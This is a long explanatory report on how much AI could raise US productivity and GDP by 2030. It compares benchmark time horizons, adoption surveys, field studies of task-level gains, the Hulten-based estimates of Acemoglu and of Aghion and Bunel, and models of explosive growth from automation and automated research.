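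The speed of AI improvement is more certain than the level of ability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the time horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Doubling AI's time horizon does not double the range of work it can do, and some doublings require more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

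METR's tasks are also unlike most office work because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. METR compares its human testers to new hires or outside contractors, who know little about the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

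Models do worse on less tidy work. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead its capabilities index. Epoch had found earlier that AI progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics. Answers in both fields are easy to verify, which makes it easier to train models on them, so Epoch cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to other work.

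*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the largest estimate of this gap, using figures on the companies' own research work. At an 80 percent success rate, benchmarks predicted that models could complete tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported from internal use and 41 times as long as those Google reported. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam extrapolated the benchmark lengths from Epoch's index. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are. But even a much smaller gap would rule out using benchmark scores to measure reach.

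Asking which tasks in each occupation resemble the ones AI can do, and revising the answer as AI improves, is a better way to set reach than using a benchmark score. The 2023 ratings made the first comparison, and updating them for current models would be more useful for setting reach than another doubling of the time horizon. Someone who relied on a benchmark score might see agents finishing day-long programming tasks and set reach at its ceiling of 0.624 today. With use at 10 percent, AI would then be doing 6 percent of all work, more than it does in the modest case in 2030.

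### Evidence for use

The starting value for AI use comes mainly from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which collects answers from a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed responses to a special set of AI questions in the survey. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms are more likely to use AI.

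Later readings are slightly higher. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at between 17 and 20 percent from mid-December to early May. By August, about a fifth of the smallest employers and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to Census data in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*.

Surveys of workers give much higher numbers than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Part of the gap arises because the firm surveys count every firm equally, so a bakery with three employees has the same weight as a bank. Employees may also use chatbots that their managers don't know about or don't think of as part of the business.

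None of these surveys measures use as the model defines it. A firm counts as a user if it writes one advertisement a week with AI, and a worker counts after asking a chatbot a few questions. Korinek and colleagues therefore made a judgment and set use at 10 percent, well below all the adoption figures. If firms with 32 percent of workers account for all use of AI, they must use it about 31 percent of the times they perform the affected tasks. That seems high for firms that, as Korinek and colleagues note, use AI on few tasks and only some of the time. Unreported use by employees at other firms would lower that share.

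Treating adoption as use is an easy mistake with large consequences. Here is AI's share of all work in mid-2026 if reach is 14 percent and each figure in turn stands for use:

| Figure entered as use | Value | AI's share of all work |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues' estimate | 10% | 1.4% |
| Firms using AI | 18% | 2.5% |
| Workers at firms using AI | 32% | 4.5% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | 41% | 5.7% |

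If either of the last two figures were the starting point, the economy would already have passed the modest case's level for 2030, and every forecast built on that figure would be too high.

By the same arithmetic, if every firm used AI as intensively as current users supposedly do, use would be about 31 percent, above the modest case but below the substantial case's 40 percent. To reach the substantial case, firms that already have AI must also use it for more of their work. The number of firms with AI does not show whether this is happening.

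Changes in survey wording can also look like changes in adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about any business function, according to a note from the Federal Reserve (2026). The new question includes uses such as marketing and bookkeeping, so joining the two series produces a jump that is partly due to the wording.

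### How fast use could grow

Historical evidence favors slow growth in the work AI does. Korinek and colleagues cite three studies of how earlier technologies spread. In one, from 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers. Another, by Paul David in 1990, compares computers with electric motors, which took decades to transform manufacturing because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from the motors. If AI requires a similar reorganization of offices, four years leaves little time for it.

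AI tools have a clear advantage over electric motors because workers already have the computers they need and can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. About four in ten workers were using generative AI for work three years after ChatGPT's release, and Allen reports that growth was strongest in the latest quarter of the data. Korinek and colleagues drew on both historical adoption and the recent uptake of leading language models. They set use in 2030 below what the recent uptake would suggest, but their substantial and extreme cases still require much faster adoption than history would suggest. The median respondent in their survey of US adults also expects use of 40 percent.

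The curves can be compared with recent data. Between mid-2026 and mid-2027, AI use has to grow by 23 percent in the modest case, 56 percent in the substantial case and 89 percent in the extreme case. Under the old survey question, the share of firms using AI grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, which is between the substantial and extreme cases.

Firms' plans suggest slower growth since then. In the survey around the turn of the year, 18 percent of firms used AI and 22 percent expected to within six months. If that rate of increase continued, the share would grow 49 percent a year, somewhat below the substantial case. Firms' plans were roughly accurate in early 2025, when about 9 percent expected to use AI within six months and about that many did. By early May 2026, the share using AI had not risen above 20 percent. But firms that already have AI can also use it more, so slower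 growth in the number of firms using it doesn't rule out the substantial case.

The worker surveys are weaker evidence for fast growth than they appear. In the substantial case, AI does three quarters of its work without a worker. Korinek and colleagues cite about the same proportion for companies that connect Claude to their own software, and about half for people who chat with Claude. Connecting AI to a company's software takes longer than opening a chatbot because someone has to build the system, test it and take responsibility for its mistakes. Most of the growth in the substantial and extreme cases would have to come from this slower kind of adoption.

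## Turning gains on tasks into GDP

In the substantial case, AI does 12 percent of all work by 2030. How much that adds to GDP depends on how much AI saves on each task and on the amount of new capital that automation attracts. In this case, the new capital adds more to GDP than the savings do.

### Hulten's theorem

Most estimates start from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity becomes cheaper, the economy's total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the fall in cost multiplied by the activity's share of total spending. If trucking accounts for 2 percent of spending and its cost falls 10 percent, TFP rises 0.2 percent. The theorem leaves out further gains from reorganizing production around cheaper trucking. These are negligible for small changes, because firms had already picked the cheapest methods available.

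Applied to AI, the theorem gives

TFP gain ≈ labor share × reach × use × gain per task

The labor share appears because reach is a share of workers' pay, and pay is only 60 percent of all income. For the substantial case, the calculation is

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. The exact solution from Korinek and colleagues is 0.029. Their published figure of 3.1 percent also includes a small contribution from faster research.

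The formula does not include the automation share. If AI cuts the cost of a contract review by a third, TFP rises by the same amount whether a lawyer still does the review with AI's help or AI does it alone.

The gain per task is measured in logarithms. A gain of 0.45 means that the cost of a task falls 36 percent, so each dollar buys 57 percent more of it. Entering 0.57 in the formula instead of 0.45 would overstate the TFP gain by about a quarter. In the extreme case, the gain is 0.80, or 123 percent more output per dollar, and entering 1.23 would overstate the TFP gain by about half.

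### How much AI saves on a task

Korinek and colleagues set the gain in mid-2026 at 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45 in the three cases. By 2030 it is still 0.30 in the modest case and reaches 0.45 and 0.80 in the other two. The starting values come from field trials and from firms that use AI heavily, including Anthropic. They are about a quarter of the gain of 1.6, equivalent to an 80 percent fall in cost, that an Anthropic study of conversations with Claude had estimated.

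Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, describe the best-known field study, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. A US customer service company gradually gave its staff an AI tool that suggested replies to customers. Productivity rose 14 percent in the first month and was about 25 percent higher after three months. A 25 percent gain is 0.22 in logarithms, below even the modest case's 0.30. But the study averages over all the work done by staff who had the tool, including chats in which they ignored its suggestions, so the gain on chats where they used AI could be larger.

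The estimated gain from AI also depends on what researchers measure. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which AI made customer service faster and raised customers' ratings. But customers were just as likely to come back for more help, so a measure based on solved problems would show no gain. AI also disrupted the work of some of the best performers.

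Gains also differ between workers. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, randomly assigned 1,174 adults to solve a business problem with or without an AI assistant. AI improved the performance of participants at all education levels, but the less educated gained much more. The gains measured in a trial on beginners may therefore be a poor guide to the gains for experts.

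The best-known trial on experts found that AI slowed them down. METR ran it between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. It covered 246 tasks in software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers had expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took about 20 percent longer with it (METR, 2026).

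The AI tools in that trial are now old, and METR has struggled to repeat it with newer ones. It started a larger trial in August 2025, but more and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who benefit most are probably missing from the sample, so the results likely understate the gain. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found an average speedup of 6 percent. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying AI likely helped programmers more by early 2026, although the trial was only very weak evidence of how much.

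The largest study of programmers, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers from the first line of code to the finished product. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved code changes by 40 percent. Agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. Quartz (2026) reports that the latest tools produced 741 percent more lines of code but only 20 percent more software releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. They also found somewhat more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use.

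| Evidence | Measured outcome | Change | Log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, after three months | Output per worker | +25% | 0.22 |
| METR, early 2025 | Time per task | +20% | −0.18 |
| TFD, late 2025 | Speed | +6% | 0.06 |
| Latest coding tools | Lines of code | +741% | 2.13 |
| Latest coding tools | Saved code changes | +180% | 1.03 |
| Latest coding tools | Software releases | +20% | 0.18 |

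The last three rows describe the same technology, but the gain ranges from 0.18 to more than 2. These rows count total output rather than output per hour, so they also reflect any extra hours developers worked. The gain in releases is the most relevant to a GDP scenario because releases are closer than lines of code to what customers buy. The two studies that come closest to measuring finished work found a gain of about 0.2, less than half the substantial case's value for 2030.

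Even when AI saves workers time, output may not rise. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers and found that 51.8 percent used generative AI for work. Generative AI reduced working time by 3.8 percent, but workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more. Most of the time saved went to leisure on the job. If the 3.8 percent applies only to users, the saving across all workers is about 2 percent. The modest case assumes that AI saves 1.2 percent of the wage bill by 2030 (4 percent of work times 0.30). Korean workers may therefore have already saved more than the modest case assumes, with little effect on measured output.

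The gain per task could still grow as AI improves. In a study of past automation, Jones and Tonetti found that machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the workers they replaced. At that rate, the gain per task would rise by about 0.05 a year, which is between the 0.028 in the substantial case and the 0.10 in the extreme case. The modest case assumes no improvement, which looks pessimistic by comparison. But Jones and Tonetti point out that if machines improve gradually, firms switch to them as soon as they cost the same as workers. The saving on a newly automated task then starts near zero, whereas the model assumes a saving of at least 26 percent from the start.

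### Two answers from one formula

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimated that AI would raise US TFP by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula and got 6.8 percent. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs to both estimates.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
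| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor share in exposed work | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

Several inputs contribute to the tenfold difference, but the largest disagreement is over exposure. Acemoglu's figure of 20 percent matches the low end of the 2023 task ratings that Korinek and colleagues used for reach. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study of the abilities each job requires, which found about 60 percent of US work exposed.

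Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent for the share of exposed tasks in which AI would be profitable comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated how much of workers' visual work American firms could profitably automate at current prices. Aghion and Bunel object that prices won't stay the same for a decade. Computing costs had been falling 22 percent a year, and at that rate AI would be profitable in about half of the exposed tasks after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80 percent.

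To estimate the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged the 14 percent gain in customer service with a 40 percent gain for professionals using ChatGPT. Aghion and Bunel used the later customer service figure of 25 percent and added a 55.8 percent gain from a study of programmers. Acemoglu had left that study out because it tested too narrow a task.

Acemoglu assumes that AI will not get cheaper over ten years, which already looks wrong. Aghion and Bunel combine a broad measure of exposure with a high average saving. A broad measure includes many tasks where AI helps only a little, so the average saving should be lower. If Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's 20 percent for exposure and kept their other inputs, they would get a TFP gain of 2.3 percent over ten years, about a third of their estimate.

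Aghion and Bunel also treat a rise in productivity as an equal fall in cost. A worwho produces 40 percent more per hour costs 29 percent less per unit of output. The cost falls by 40 percent only if the worker finishes the same work in 40 percent less time. If their 40 percent figure refers to extra output, the ten-year gain would be about 5 percent instead of 6.8. Their estimated gain is 0.07 percentage points a year with every input at the lowest value they consider, and 1.24 with every input at the highest.

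The modest case uses almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's estimate and gives almost the same TFP gain, but the gain arrives by 2030 instead of after ten years. None of Korinek and colleagues' cases is therefore as slow as his.

A common objection to Acemoglu's estimate is that the formula leaves out important ways AI could affect the economy. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that he ignores the most important ones, especially speeding up research. The formula covers only existing tasks that become cheaper. It omits new products because they have no share of today's spending.

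### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In the substantial case, GDP ends up 8.3 percent above the no-AI path, although TFP rises only 3.1 percent. Most of the difference comes from capital, which by 2030 is 13.8 percent higher than it would have been without AI. When AI takes over a task, a firm pays for computing instead of labor, and the worker is free to produce something else.

The growth formula that defines TFP adds up these parts, using logarithms and the average of the starting and final income shares. TFP contributes 3.0 percentage points. Capital contributes 5.4 points, because its log increase is 12.9 percent and it earns 42 percent of income. Higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. The total is 8.0 points in logarithms, or 8.3 percent.

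How much capital comes in depends partly on the elasticity across tasks, which measures how readily the economy shifts toward tasks that become cheaper. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. If one task becomes 10 percent cheaper than the others, the economy does about 5 percent more of it, so spending on that task falls. Economists call such tasks complements because each is more useful alongside the others. A law firm that can draft contracts at half the cost won't draft twice as many, because each contract also needs a client, a negotiation and a signature. As AI makes drafting cheaper, a larger share of the firm's spending goes to the work AI can't do.

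Korinek and colleagues give an approximate formula for output per worker relative to the no-AI path. In it, m, d and a are reach, use and gain per task, ψ is the automation share, ρ is the new-task ratio and σ is the elasticity across tasks:

output gain ≈ mda + (1 − ρ)ψmd − (1 − σ)ψmda − σ × (capital share / labor share) × rise in the rental price of capital

| Part of the formula | Substantial case | Value |
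|---|---|---|
| Savings on tasks | 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 | +0.0540 |
| Work moved to capital, less new tasks | 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.12 | +0.0675 |
| Lower spending on automated tasks | 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.054 | −0.0203 |
| More expensive capital | 0.5 × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.045 | −0.0150 |
| Total | | 0.0862 |

This formula uses the same savings on tasks as Hulten's theorem, but here they add 0.054 instead of 0.032. The figure is larger because a more productive economy also invests more, and the formula includes the output from that investment.

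The next line, automation, adds the most. AI does 12 percent of work, three quarters of it alone, so it automates 9 percent of tasks. One new task for workers appears for every four that AI automates, so workers lose a net 6.75 percent of tasks. Capital now does that work, and the workers who used to do it add to output elsewhere.

That line assumes that firms spend as much on an automated task as they used to pay workers for it. Because tasks are complements, firms spend less on a task once it becomes cheaper, so they add less capital. This subtracts 0.020. Finally, demand for capital raises its rental price by about 4.5 percent, which discourages some investment and subtracts another 0.015.

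The total of 0.086 means GDP is 9.0 percent above the no-AI path. The published figure of 8.3 percent is lower because the formula assumes every displaced worker has already found a new job.

If AI only helps workers and never replaces them, the same formula still gives a TFP gain of about 3 percent in the substantial case, but GDP rises only about 5 percent instead of 9. Economists who agree on how much AI improves productivity can therefore disagree widely about GDP if they differ on how much AI will replace workers.

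A smaller gain per task lowers GDP surprisingly little. If the gain in 2030 were 0.22, as in the customer service study, instead of 0.45, the TFP gain would fall by half, to about 1.6 percent. But GDP would still be 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, because automation would draw in almost as much capital. The weak evidence for large savings on tasks therefore casts more doubt on the model's TFP figures than on its GDP figures, which depend more on how much work AI takes over.

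Published estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one, and Demirer and colleagues estimate only 0.25 between AI and human effort in software. This uncertainty has little effect on GDP in the substantial case, where raising the elasticity from 0.25 to 1 increases the formula's result only from 8.8 to 9.4 percent.

### The results beside other estimates

The table gives the model's results for the start of 2030. Growth rates cover the preceding year.

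| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Capital above the no-AI path | 0 | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |

The modest case adds about ten months of ordinary growth by 2030. If growth continued at the extreme case's final rate, income per person would double every five years, compared with every 35 years over the past century.

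Aghion and Bunel calculate that computers and the internet added about 0.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1996 and 2007, and that electricity added 1.3 points a year in Europe in the 1920s. These figures are for output per hour of work, so they are more comparable to GDP growth than to TFP growth. Even in its final year, the modest case adds 0.4 points to GDP growth, half as much as the computer boom. The substantial case adds 3.4 points in its final year, more than twice as much as electricity.

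Comparing the model with other forecasts is harder because their horizons differ and most report TFP rather than GDP. Three OECD economists start from Acemoglu's method and put AI's contribution to TFP growth at 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year over the next decade, according to an abstract quoted in *奇跡か伝説か?*, a Japanese blog post (himaginary, 2025). A later version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), projects gains for 65 American industries and arrives at up to 0.9 points a year. The gains are largest in services that rely on knowledge and smallest in manual work. This unevenness could hold back overall growth, because spending tends to shift toward industries where costs haven't fallen.

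The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects much less. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists the group's estimate as a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055.

| Estimate | Productivity gain | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% | Ten years | 0.07 |
| Modest case | 0.7% | 2024 to 2030 | 0.12 |
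| Penn Wharton | 1.5%, then 3% | To 2035, then to 2055 | 0.1–0.2 at peak |
| OECD economists | 3–9% | Ten years | 0.3–0.9 |
| Substantial case | 3.1% | 2024 to 2030 | 0.51 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 6.8% | Ten years | 0.68 |
| Extreme case | 13.4% | 2024 to 2030 | 2.10 |

The MIT Stone Center calculated yearly averages for the three cases, but the averages don't show how late the gains arrive. In the substantial case, AI adds an average of 0.51 points a year to TFP growth, but it adds 1.3 points in the final year, which is more than the top of the OECD range.

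Korinek and colleagues describe Penn Wharton's forecast as comparable to their substantial case, but it is much closer to their modest case in Apollo Academy's figures. Apollo's table isn't fully reliable, though, since it lists Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2 to 0.4 points a year when their own central figure is 0.68.

Comparing GDP with TFP can also mislead. The substantial case's 8.3 percent is for GDP in 2030, while Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent is for TFP after ten years, so the similar figures don't mean that the forecasts nearly agree. The substantial case's TFP gain by 2030 is less than half of Aghion and Bunel's, though it comes in about half the time.

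### Where the formulas go wrong

Hulten's theorem becomes less accurate as changes get larger. In the extreme case it gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144, while the model's more exact formula gives 0.122. The error is about a tenth in the substantial case and negligible in the modest one. The theorem overstates the gain because it keeps each task's share of spending at its 2024 level. In the model, those shares shrink as tasks become cheaper, so further savings on them matter less.

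The theorem also assumes that markets work efficiently. Aghion and Bunel doubt this for AI because a few large companies control much of the data and computing power. They argue that weak competition policy let the technology giants of the internet era discourage new firms, which eventually slowed growth. The same companies enter the AI era dominant. If they used that position to keep prices high, other firms would use AI less and save less on each task.

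GDP can overstate the benefit because it includes spending to replace worn-out capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital is worth about 3.5 years of GDP and wears out at 5 percent a year. In the substantial case, replacing the additional capital as it wears out would therefore take about 2.4 percent of GDP a year. That leaves a gain of about 6 percent, rather than 8.3, for consumption and new investment.

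Other benefits never enter GDP. If AI makes customer service more pleasant but the price and the number of calls stay the same, statisticians will usually record no growth. The leisure that Korean workers gained doesn't count either. Most of what people do with AI at home, such as planning a trip or getting help with a child's homework, is also left out, and Korinek and colleagues assign it no value. Forecasters have often ignored such benefits. According to a table compiled by Cunningham (2025), the 2023 forecasts by Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek don't discuss consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

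## Building the fast-growth case

Growth is usually slow because workers are scarce. A company can buy a second machine for every worker, but the second adds less than the first because the same person has to run both. To get growth of 15 percent a year, an economic model has to remove this limit. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe two ways AI could do so. It could replace workers in producing goods and services, or speed up research, including research on AI itself.

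### Replacing workers with capital

If machines can do everything that workers do, total output is the sum of what the two produce:

output = A × capital + B × labor

A is what a dollar of capital produces in a year, and B is what a worker produces. Part of the output pays for new machines, and part of their output pays for more. Each new machine is as productive as the last because it needs no worker, so growth stays fast even if technology stops improving.

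Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate the three futures that Korinek had outlined in 2023. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine would need to do them, and assume that machines can do harder tasks every year. In business as usual, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows about 2 percent a year, and wages nearly keep up. In the other two cases, machines can do every task after 20 years or after five, and growth eventually settles at 18 percent a year. This figure follows from a standard formula for how fast people let their consumption grow:

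growth = (A − discount rate − depreciation) / η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18

The discount rate measures people's impatience, and η measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a sacrifice now for more later. The result depends heavily on A. If a dollar of capital produced 30 cents a year instead of 50, growth would be 8 percent instead of 18. Growth of 18 percent would also require people to save 56 percent of the economy's output.

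Wages collapse in both fast cases. In the 20-year case, they rise slightly, then fall before automation is complete. In the five-year case, they collapse after about three years. Workers then earn no more than it costs to use the machines that could replace them. With the paper's starting values, that is a little over a third of the original wage.

Wages can collapse even without full automation. They also fall if machines take over tasks faster than the economy adds capital, because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Korinek and Suh show this in a fourth case, where a burst of automation stops short of the hardest tasks. Wages collapse early on, then start rising again around the ninth year as capital catches up.

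By 2030, AI in the extreme case of Korinek and colleagues has automated only 27 percent of the work people did in 2024, but growth reaches 15 percent because the automation happens so quickly. AI's share of all work rises along the model's S-shaped curves from 17 percent at the start of 2029 to 30 percent a year later. If the curves continued, AI would take over another 12 percent of work in 2030, 9 percent in 2031 and 5 percent in 2032. This source of growth would soon fade because the economy would be running out of office work to automate. Sustaining 15 percent growth for decades would take capable robots or much faster research.

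### Letting growth pay for automation

In both of these models, the authors choose how fast automation proceeds. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy, instead calculates this pace from investment. Spending on chips and on hardware and software research raises "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, and do them more cheaply. Output rises, and part of the increase pays for more chips and research.

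In the default run, the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a review of the model. *On Not Feeling the AGI* describes the default result as roughly 30 percentage points of additional growth a year. The timing already looks wrong, because CBO expects the US economy to grow 1.8 percent in 2027.

The boom comes so early partly because a single planner makes all the investment decisions and knows in advance how much computing full automation requires. The planner therefore builds enormous capacity right away. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that investment in computing could exceed 10 percent of world GDP, about 50 times its level when the paper was published. Real investors don't know what the next data center will be able to do, and many would wait to find out.

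Users of *GATE* can switch on three frictions: investors' uncertainty, research benefits that investors can't capture, and difficulty in moving displaced workers to new jobs. With all three switched on, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* still reports growth of 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. This suggests that the model can produce fast growth without assuming perfect foresight. But the result relies on a simplified view of work, since the model ranks all tasks on one scale of difficulty and doesn't separate physical tasks from cognitive ones.

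Other models of advanced AI produce much slower growth. In RAND's simulation of 2025 to 2045, the economy grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster with autonomous AI agents than with AI used only as a tool.

### Research that speeds up research

Automating research alone may raise growth less than expected, because each advance takes more effort than the last. Economists can summarize this with the return to research, the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises if research effort rises 1 percent and stays there. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for the US economy as a whole. If AI did all the research at that return but production still needed workers, technology would grow only 50 percent faster in the long run, though a burst of rapid progress could come first.

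The effect is larger if machines also do much of the production. Better ideas then raise output, part of the output becomes new capital, and the capital does more research. In a simplified form of the condition in both Trammell and Korinek and Korinek and Suh, growth keeps accelerating if

share of research automated × return to research > 1 − capital share of income

Economists call the result a singularity because output in the equations becomes infinite within a finite time. In reality, some limit that the equations leave out would prevent this.

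Capital now earns about 40 percent of income, so the right side is 0.6. Even with all research automated, a return of one third is too low. It is still too low in the extreme case, where capital earns 55 percent of income and the right side falls to 0.45. The capital share would have to exceed two thirds for a return of one third to be enough.

But the return varies greatly between fields. Trammell and Korinek give estimates of about 5 for computer chips and more than 1 for AI software, both far above the threshold. These figures may be too high because they credit all progress in a field to its own researchers, when some of it came from other fields. They still explain why economists who study AI research expect much more acceleration than those who use the average for all research.

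*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research fields separately. Progress in one field helps the others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. In the paper's simulation, having AI do all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors is enough to produce a singularity within six years.

| Model | What AI does | Growth |
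|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, 5- and 20-year cases | Every task | 18% a year after full automation |
| *GATE*, default | A rising share of all tasks | 23% in 2027 |
| *GATE*, three frictions | 40% of tasks | 12% a year at that point |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme case | Automates 27% of tasks | 15% in the final year |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research, 5% elsewhere | Singularity within six years |
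| RAND | Acts as an agent, not just a tool | 3.8 points a year faster |

### Why research adds so little in the extreme case

In the extreme case, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.61 percent by 2030. Korinek and colleagues make several assumptions that keep the effect small.

The fast-growth case assumes that research spending takes the same rising share of GDP with or without AI. GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, so research effort is too, and most of that increase comes near the end of the period. AI's share of the work is also no larger in research than in the rest of the economy, so laboratory work and other physical tasks still limit research.

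Ideas also get harder to find, and the additional research has little time to produce results. The stock of ideas grows 1.67 percent a year without AI and 2.02 percent in the extreme case's final year. Under the model's formula, even doubling all research effort in mid-2026 would raise the stock of ideas by only about 5 percent by 2030, and a tenfold increase would raise it by about 36 percent.

The last assumption matters most for self-improving AI. In the model, new ideas make workers more productive but don't help AI take over more tasks or do them more cheaply. Korinek and colleagues instead include any self-improvement in the gain per task, which they raise from 0.45 to 0.80 by assumption. The 0.61 percent is therefore weak evidence of how much self-improving AI would matter, and they regard their research effects as a lower bound.

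Research effort could grow far more than 32 percent if AI were able to do the work of researchers. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The world has roughly that many human researchers. The total capacity of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, it would be 28 times as large in early 2030 as in early 2026.

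More than one outside reviewer told Anthropic that the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while others saw the extreme case as only a thought experiment. Both criticisms could be right, because the assumed reach and use of AI may be too high for 2030 even if the assumed effect on research is too small.

### The case against fast growth

The main theoretical objection is that production has weak links, meaning tasks that still have to be done however cheap the others become. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the extreme case, and Christopher Tonetti argue that weak links limit the growth explosion. They think tasks are even harder to substitute for one another than the extreme case assumes.

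Under the model's TFP formula, if AI did the 30 percent of work it does in the extreme case at no cost, TFP would rise by at most 49 percent, because the other tasks would cost as much as before. If AI did all cognitive work for free, TFP would reach at most about 2.6 times its level without AI. With an elasticity across tasks of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the limits would be a 30 percent rise and 1.9 times the level without AI.

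These limits are well above the extreme case, in which TFP rises only 13 percent. Lowering the elasticity to 0.25 would reduce that gain by just one percentage point. Weak links are therefore a much better argument against a singularity than against a few years of rapid growth. Davidson and colleagues dispute even the argument against a singularity. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but they assume AI will eventually do the physical tasks too.

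Construction is a more serious problem for a scenario that ends in 2030. In the extreme case, the final capital stock is 56 percent above the no-AI path. Capital in the model is normally worth 3.5 years of GDP, so the additional capital would be worth about $66 trillion. The United States spent about $0.5 trillion on information-processing equipment in 2024, according to Trammell and Korinek. Adding $66 trillion in three and a half years would take roughly half of everything the country produced in that time, on top of normal investment.

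Korinek and colleagues reply that the capital for automated office work is mostly computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. But they acknowledge assuming more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. Lowering the capital supply elasticity from 3 to 1 would reduce the extreme case's GDP gain over the no-AI path from 32 percent to 21 percent. Even then, the additional capital would be worth about $39 trillion.

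Energy and raw materials could also limit growth. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply that accounts for 10 percent of income. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years, and growth eventually stops. This result depends on there being no technological progress other than automation. In Trammell and Korinek's corresponding formula, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the resource's share of income. If technology improved 1 percent a year, growth would settle at 1 / 0.10, or 10 percent a year.

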